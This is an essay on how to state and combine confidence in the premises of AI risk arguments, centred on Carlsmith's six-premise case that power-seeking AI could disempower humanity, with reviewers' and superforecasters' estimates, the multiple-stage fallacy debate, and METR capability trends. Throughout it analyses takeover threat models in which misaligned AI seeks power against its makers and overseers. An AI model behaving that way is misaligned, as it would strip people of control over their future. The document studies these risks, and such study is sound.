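# Confidence in the premises of AI risk arguments, with and without numbers

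## What it means to be confident in a premise

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually concern superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The arguments come in many versions, but most rest on a handful of premises, the claims an argument needs in order to reach its conclusion. A short version has three:

- A: People will build superhuman AI.
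- B: It will be hard to align, that is, hard to give goals that match what its makers intend.
- C: Misaligned superhuman systems could take control away from humans.

If all three are true, humanity is in danger of losing control of its own future, perhaps for good. Two people can agree that this conclusion follows and still reach opposite views of the danger, because they differ in how sure they are of the premises. One might think every premise is nearly certain, while the other thinks A is likely, B doubtful and C far-fetched. Neither has made a mistake in logic, and going over the logic again will not change either person's mind.

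Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) give some evidence in *Why They Disagree* that real disputes look like this. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to compare optimists about AI with pessimists. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss), about two thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or what causes what, and only 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to grow more capable gradually, with countermeasures keeping up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance. The shares are rough, because the guests all come from one podcast and language models did the sorting.

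### Credence

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a claim a credence, and write it as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 1 means full belief in the claim, 0 means full belief that it is false, and 0.5 means the person finds the claim and its denial equally believable. A person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in premise B has a credence of 0.3 that it is false.

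What the number measures is less obvious. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, considered the idea that it is the strength of a feeling and rejected it: the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. He proposed to measure a belief by how far its owner is prepared to act on it. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who might know. The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. Ramsey's formula is

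credence = 1 − (cost of the longest acceptable detour) / (value of arriving at the right place − value of arriving at the wrong one).

Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 10 units more than arriving at the wrong one. If the traveller would accept losing at most 3 units to a detour, the credence is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

Bets work in the same way. Someone with a credence of two thirds in a claim is just willing to risk £2 to win £1 on it. Ramsey thought this method was sound but inexact, because some people enjoy gambling, others dislike it, and an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Bets on human extinction have a further problem, since anyone who correctly bet that it would happen could not collect the winnings.

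### Combining the premises

The conclusion of the three-premise argument needs A, B and C to be true together. To work out a credence in that, one needs conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. It is a ratio:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Ramsey explained a person's credence in B given A as roughly the odds at which they would now bet on B, with the bet cancelled if A turns out to be false. He distinguished this from the credence they would have in B after learning A, because learning A might also change their other beliefs.

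Turned around, the ratio becomes a rule for multiplying. Bayes (1763), in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, proved it for two events: multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second "on supposition the 1st happens". For three claims it becomes the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that people will build superhuman AI, 0.5 that it will be hard to align if they do, and 0.4 that misaligned systems could take control if both of those hold. Their credence that all three premises are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Someone who puts each factor at 0.9 gets 0.73. The same rule applies to arguments with more premises, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six.

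The suppositions matter a good deal. Suppose the same person forgets them and gives a plain credence for each premise, counting B and C as false in any future without superhuman AI. The plain credence in B is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If there is still a 0.1 chance that misaligned systems could take control even if alignment proves easy, perhaps because some builders are careless, the plain credence in C is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Multiplying the three plain credences gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.064, less than half the right answer of 0.16, although the person's beliefs have not changed. The multiplication counts the doubt about whether anyone will build superhuman AI three times.

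Supposing that an earlier premise is true can also lower confidence in a later one. If companies could only reach superhuman AI by first learning to steer weaker systems, then alignment has gone fairly well in any future that contains superhuman AI, and the probability of B given A should be lower than a first guess.

Multiplying plain credences is safe only when the claims are independent, which Bayes defined as one happening neither raising nor lowering the probability of the rest. Someone who doesn't know how two claims are related can only put limits on the probability that both are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), that probability is at most the smaller of the two individual probabilities and at least their sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Two premises at 0.7 each could therefore have a joint probability anywhere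 from 0.4 to 0.7, and it would be 0.49 if they were independent.

### Likely, or well supported

"I'm not confident that superhuman AI will be hard to align" is ambiguous. The speaker may think the claim is unlikely, or may think it's quite likely but admit that this estimate is based on very little evidence.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished probability, which he said depended on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from weight, his term for the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but either way it leaves "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He returned to the distinction in his *General Theory*, where he wrote that it would be foolish to rely much on matters that are "very uncertain". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight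 of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he added a footnote to explain that he did not mean "very improbable".

One coin has landed heads 500 times in a thousand tosses, while another has never been tossed and nobody knows whether it is biased. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for both, but the two credences respond very differently to new evidence. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) gives a rule for a forecaster who starts with no preference among the possible biases. After r heads in n tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

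| Coin | Credence in heads now | After one more head | After ten more heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed 1,000 times, 500 heads | 0.500 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |
| Never tossed | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.917 |

Philosophers call this resistance to change resiliency. Those who think a single number is enough to describe a belief use resiliency to argue that the weight of the evidence shows up in the person's conditional probabilities, even when two beliefs have the same number. Their critics answer that this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the well-tested coin than on the untested one, since equal credences give them no reason to.

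A credence can also be based on substantial evidence without being resilient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes three tennis matches that the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin invented. In the first, you know that the players are evenly matched. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you know that one player is far better but not which one. A credence of 0.5 that the first server will win fits all three. In the third match, you know something important, but a few games would still move your credence most of the way to 0 or 1. A person might likewise have a credence of 0.5 in premise B because they are sure that alignment will prove either fairly easy or close to impossible but can't tell which.

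It helps to ask what would change an estimate as well as how high it is. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that there is no generally accepted method for formalising the weight of an argument, and defends one candidate.

### Calibration

A credence can be high and backed by plenty of evidence and still be a poor guide to what happens. The usual way to check credences against outcomes is calibration. In Dawid's definition, forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other probability they use. Experienced weather forecasters are fairly well calibrated, but experts on world affairs may not be. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy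 scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose dry and wet days alternate forever. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of those days. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is slightly miscalibrated, but far more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Vohra prove that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of ending up calibrated, whatever the weather does, by following a suitable rule for choosing forecasts partly at random.

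Calibration is a property of many forecasts, which makes it hard to apply to AI risk. Foster and Vohra begin by asking whether a 25% forecast of rain was wrong if it then rains. One wet day cannot settle this, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see rain after one in four of their 25% forecasts. They add that a fair test, one that almost never fails a forecaster who has the true probabilities, would more or less have to pass everybody if it were based on a single day.

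A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong if the forecast was 0 or 1. It can also favour one forecaster over another. If one person gave an event 10% and another gave it 60%, and it happens, the outcome favours the second by six to one. But it doesn't show that 10% was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Humanity will find out at most once whether the first superhuman systems take control, so that outcome alone could not show that a 10% forecast was miscalibrated.

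Ramsey's solution to this difficulty was to judge the habit that produces an opinion. He argued that a single opinion can be praised or blamed only for being true or false. But someone who always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome has a habit, and the best degree of belief for that habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. For AI risk, this suggests checking how a person's other forecasts turned out and then deciding which of them are relevant, which is harder. Someone with an excellent record on elections a year away may have no record on technologies that do not exist yet. Ramsey recognized this problem in notes from 1928, where he asked what to expect of a red-haired man of 60, given the death rate for all men of that age and twenty red-haired men he had known who all lived to 70. He found no formula for combining the two, and could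 only put the evidence before himself and "let it act on my mind".

### Forms an answer can take

People express their confidence in a premise in different ways, and everyday speech mixes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes examples of a party that will "probably" win an election, a coin "just as likely" to land heads as tails, and a "30% chance" of rain. Statements of confidence in the premises of an AI risk argument take four main forms.

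- **A single number**, such as 0.6 for premise B. It goes straight into the chain rule. The standing complaint is false precision: if 0.6, why not 0.61?
- **A range**, such as 0.3 to 0.8. Formally this stands for a set of probabilities, which one can picture as a committee whose members each have a single number. The well-tested coin gets 0.5 and nothing else, while the untested one may get everything from 0 to 1. It is tempting to read the width as a measure of how little evidence there is, but two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other also produce a wide range.
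- **A ranking**: surer of A than of B, and surer of B than of C. It leaves out the size of the gaps. Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities allow this much and no more, and that others cannot even be put in order.
- **A word**, such as "likely" or "low". Words are easy to give and easy to misread unless speaker and listener share a list of what each one means, and the chain rule cannot multiply them until someone turns them into numbers.

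Neither "0.6" nor "likely" conveys the weight of evidence behind an estimate. To convey that, a writer has to add a second statement about how much evidence there is and how far the estimate might move.

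## Carlsmith's six premises with six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out an argument for AI risk as six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability and multiplied these with the chain rule, arriving at a chance of about 5% that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Other writers have since used the list as a template. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to the six premises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the risk is tiny, treats the list as a leading version of the argument.

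The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. This definition is less demanding than superhuman AI, because a system could meet it while being worse than humans at many things.

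| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, supposing the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
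| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the six credences. When he left to join the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than was typical there.

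Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the 40% for disempowerment applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Thorstad's restatement states each premise unconditionally, so Carlsmith's numbers do not apply to it.

The alignment premise is also narrower than "alignment is hard", because it compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that somebody would want to use. A person could be sure that alignment is very hard and still give this premise a low probability if they expected unsafe systems to be so obviously unsafe that nobody would deploy them.

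### Where the numbers came from

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He did not derive any of them from his own statistical model or from a record of similar events, and only his credence about timelines drew much on other people's forecasts.

- **Timelines, 65%.** A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on the human brain and on trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought that anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".
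- **Incentives, 80%.** Planning and an understanding of the wider world seem useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. The other 20% was for the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those jobs just as well.
- **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** Developers choose systems by how well they perform and do not directly control what the systems aim at, which makes full alignment look very difficult. But training hard against any visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should catch many problems before deployment.
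- **High-impact failures, 65%.** If unsafe systems are easier to build and tempting to use, the less careful companies will probably use them, and others will feel pressure to follow. Against this, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and a trillion-dollar mistake is one that everybody has strong reasons to avoid.
- **Disempowerment, 40%.** A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from humanity losing control of everything. Still, a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble.
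- **Catastrophe, 95%.** Carlsmith said he had not thought about this one very much.

The report contains a lot of argument, but Carlsmith used judgement to get from the arguments to "40%" rather than "25%" or "60%". He said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had two general doubts, which both suggest that his number might be too high. The whole story seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

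He gave numbers anyway because he thought phrases like "significant risk" made it harder for other people to see where they disagreed with him. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy also asked reviewers for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible" and "unlikely".

### Changing one number at a time

Halving any one of the six credences halves the total, but raising a low credence to certainty increases the total more than raising a high one. If Carlsmith had been certain of the catastrophe premise, the total would have risen from 5.1% to only 5.4%. Certainty about the alignment difficulty premise would have raised it to 12.8%, the highest total that changing a single credence can produce.

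This puts some limits on what the 2022 revision could have been. If the rise above 10% came from one premise alone, Carlsmith must have raised his credence in either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Smaller changes to several premises could also have produced the rise. Carlsmith gave one hint in a reply included in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI. He said he was thinking about revising the disempowerment premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than he had assumed. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 0.1% with low estimates for all the premises to about 40% with high ones.

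Replacing Carlsmith's probabilities with other people's is more informative. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, to review Carlsmith's report and estimate each premise. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reported the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

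| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Carlsmith's total if this premise were certain | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with their number for this premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 58% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 5% | 0.6% |
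| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%, although they were more worried than Carlsmith about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how hard alignment would be. Multiplying the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty gives 42% with their numbers and 21% with his. They were much less worried about what happens afterwards. The product of the other three premises is 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They expected people to contain the damage, and on the last premise they thought it more likely than not that even permanent disempowerment would not count as an existential catastrophe.

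Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. The written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he did not know how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He also thought the last premise was mostly a question for ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant. But he accepted that their lower numbers had to make him a little less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

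Their other answers are harder to reconcile. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the probability they gave APS systems by the same date. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith was unsure whether they differ enough to explain the gap. The superforecasters also estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

### The reviewers' spread

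Twelve other reviewers, several of them philosophers or AI safety researchers, gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to above 77%. Half gave 2% or less. The table compares six of the twelve with Carlsmith.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
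| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | above 77% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought that APS systems probably would not arrive by 2070, but that if they did and were hard to align, serious failures were almost certain. The anonymous reviewer thought they very probably would arrive, but expected early warnings to prevent serious failures. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore alarm Wallace a good deal and the anonymous reviewer hardly at all, a difference that can't be seen in the two overall figures.

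Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from two of Thorstad's probabilities, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and doubted that any loss of human control would be permanent. Some readers' estimates were much closer to Carlsmith's. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

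Some of the spread may come from people reading the premises differently. Ben Garfinkel, whose total was 0.4%, wrote in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he found it hard to put a probability on the central claim because he was unsure what counted as disempowering nearly all of humanity. He asked about a world run by digital copies of human brains, and Carlsmith answered that it would depend on whether the copies are human and on how far people had intended the change. Two people who expect the same future could give different probabilities of disempowerment if they disagree about such cases.

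### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers thought the method itself made the overall probability too low. The objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works, whose example was Donald Trump's run for the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning it. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% should have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

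Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that people who break a claim into steps tend to make three mistakes. First, they don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Even those who know they should do this don't change their minds enough, because imagining that Trump has won the early contests is much less convincing than watching him do it. Second, they forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. Third, they avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident, so each extra step lowers the total, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more steps.

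The first mistake can make the final probability far too low, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that six premises all depend on how competently governments and companies handle AI, but are otherwise independent. Each premise has a 40% chance of being true if they are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each premise on its own then has a probability of 65%, and multiplying the six together gives 7.5%. The correct probability that all six are true is 27%, because incompetence makes every premise more likely at once. If five of the premises are true, governments and companies are almost certainly incompetent, so the sixth has a probability of 89%.

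Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. He wrote that if people try to look reasonably uncertain at each step, an argument with n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Small differences in the credences certainly have a large effect on the total. Carlsmith's six credences average 61% (the geometric mean, which is the right average for a product). A six-step total of 77% requires an average of about 96%, and even a total of 50% requires an average of 89%.

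Soares also tested himself with a three-premise version of the argument. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. With quickly chosen numbers for all six premises, he got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he was making the mistake too, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

Two other sets of forecasts may show the same effect. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they stated, and Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, well short of his stated 65%. Neither gap is clear evidence, though. Kokotajlo's overall figure may include catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, and the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises 10% and 10%, 90% and 40%, and 40% and 90%. The median for each premise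 is 40%, and multiplying those gives 16%, but the forecasters' own totals are 1%, 36% and 36%, with a median of 36%.

The Trump example is also weaker than it looks, because it is a single forecast that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had used a long list of steps to estimate how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

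### Why split the argument at all?

Carlsmith knew about the objection when he wrote the report. He answered that leaving an argument in one piece is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to be true. In the exchange with Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and a forecaster would be wrong not to separate them. Carlsmith thought the skill lay in splitting an argument where it naturally divides. If a common cause like incompetence links several premises, it should become a premise itself.

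A forecaster who joined the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave a practical reason for splitting a prediction into steps. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash leading to war. Going through the steps in between usually lowers the estimate and makes it more accurate. However, the forecaster could not remember using more than four steps.

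Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original total. But the match is weak evidence about whether the number of steps had biased him, since he deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions. Soares's two totals, one of them based on quickly chosen numbers, are probably a better test, though they come from one person who already believed in the effect.

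Carlsmith gave a more specific answer to the worry about other routes to catastrophe. He argued that almost any catastrophe of this kind must involve APS systems or something close to them, a trillion dollars of damage, and disempowerment that is itself a catastrophe. His premises then miss two main routes. People might build the systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, or they might get alignment wrong even though it is fairly easy. In the discussion of the draft, he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If he was right, adding them would at most double his total to about 10%, still far below 77%.

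### Survival as the conjunction

If catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, it is avoided when any one of them is false. Carlsmith restated his argument in this disjunctive form in an appendix, in case people give low probabilities to any claim because scepticism seems more virtuous. This form breaks down his 95% probability of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. About 35 percentage points came from worlds where APS systems are not feasible by 2070, 13 from worlds where they are feasible but the incentives to build them are weak, and 31 from worlds where the incentives are strong but aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones. The remaining 16 or so came from worlds where the first three premises all hold but catastrophe is still avoided.

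Soares pointed out that this does nothing to answer the objection. A person who says "maybe" to each of six ways of surviving will end up very confident of survival, just as a person who says "maybe" to six steps towards catastrophe will end up thinking it unlikely. For a fair test, one should also write survival as a conjunction. His example has three conditions for humanity to reach 2070 alive:

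- It has at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of alignment turns out to be pretty easy.
- The researchers are competent and take alignment seriously.

With credences of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said were not his own, the chance that all three hold is 22.5%. A reader who took that as the chance of survival would put the risk at 77.5%. No number in this list or in Carlsmith's looks extreme, but this list seems to make survival unlikely, while Carlsmith's seems to make it almost certain.

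Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. A mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem, for instance, and some worlds with less than 20 years would still turn out fine. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition fails, and suppose that survival is certain when all three hold. Then

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

This gives 22.5% if s is zero and 61% if s is 50%. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, s has to be about 94%, so a person who accepts Soares's three numbers can agree with Carlsmith only if they think the three conditions hardly matter.

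Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought that people underrate how much survival requires. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares AI to a board game, where players think about which positions would let them win. Humanity has to reach a position in which nobody, anywhere, will deploy a system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises make it natural to ask how likely one system or one company is to cause a disaster. But if 20 companies each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64%. People seem to be bad at noticing how small risks add up. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on nuclear reactors, which can have a high chance of breaking down even when each part is very reliable, because one failed part is enough.

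But the 64% assumes that the companies fail independently. If they all use the same safety methods, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster could be as low as 5%. Ignoring what the premises have in common made the total too low when catastrophe needed every step, but here it makes the total too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this version of the mistake.

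Carlsmith agreed with Lifland that it was important to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought asking for a "win" was too broad, since it brings in human misuse of AI, disappointing futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable.

Most of the probability also falls outside both lists. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's numbers and the three in Soares's example would put 5% on worlds where everything needed for catastrophe happens and 22.5% on worlds where everything needed for safety happens. That leaves about 72% for worlds where neither list is entirely true. For example, there might be only ten years to prepare but alignment is easy, or alignment is hard but a serious accident frightens governments into acting. Carlsmith expected people to avoid catastrophe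 in nearly all such worlds. In support of this view, one commenter on the draft said that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen. Soares expected most of these worlds to end badly because he thought societies fail to act on warnings, as he believed they had failed to do after the coronavirus pandemic.

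## The evidence for two premises: superhuman AI will be built, and it will be hard to align

Carlsmith and most of his reviewers reached their probabilities by judgement. The evidence that could give those numbers a firmer basis differs from premise to premise. For premise A, that people will build superhuman AI, researchers have years of measurements that forecasters can extrapolate. Nobody has a similar series for premise B, that superhuman AI will be hard to align, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet and may not behave like current ones. People who believe B rely on theory, analogies and the behaviour of today's models.

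### Extending a measured trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

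If that rate continues, the horizon t months after November 2026 will be

horizon = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74), or about 22 months. A model should therefore complete half of the year-long tasks of this kind by the autumn of 2028.

This calculation assumes that METR measured today's horizon correctly, that the doubling time stays the same, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. Critics have questioned all three assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. Naam (2026) makes a larger correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.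 He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The table applies these corrections, and the slower doubling time of earlier years, to the 27 hours.

| Assumption | Months to a one-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 | autumn 2028 |
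| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 27 | early 2029 |
| True horizon 41 times shorter | 42 | spring 2030 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 210 days | 43 | mid-2030 |
| 41 times shorter and doubling every 210 days | 80 | mid-2033 |

Even a huge error in the starting point pushes the forecast date back by less than two years, because exponential growth makes up the difference in a few doublings. The doubling time matters more. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, it will push the date back further than the factor of 41 does.

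So far the doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Forecasters who extended the older trend underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. November's 27 hours is not directly comparable with her original forecast, though the two look close, because METR measured it on harder tasks.

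Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed, but nobody has data on tasks that take a year.

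The assumption that success carries over to other work is the hardest to defend. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and a program rewards the good ones. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much of the work that superhuman AI would have to do has no such answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in coding and mathematics and warned that other work might not have seen the same speed-up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI's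 office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Proofs of open problems

The mathematical results of 2026 are a different sort of evidence because they show what AI has already done. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

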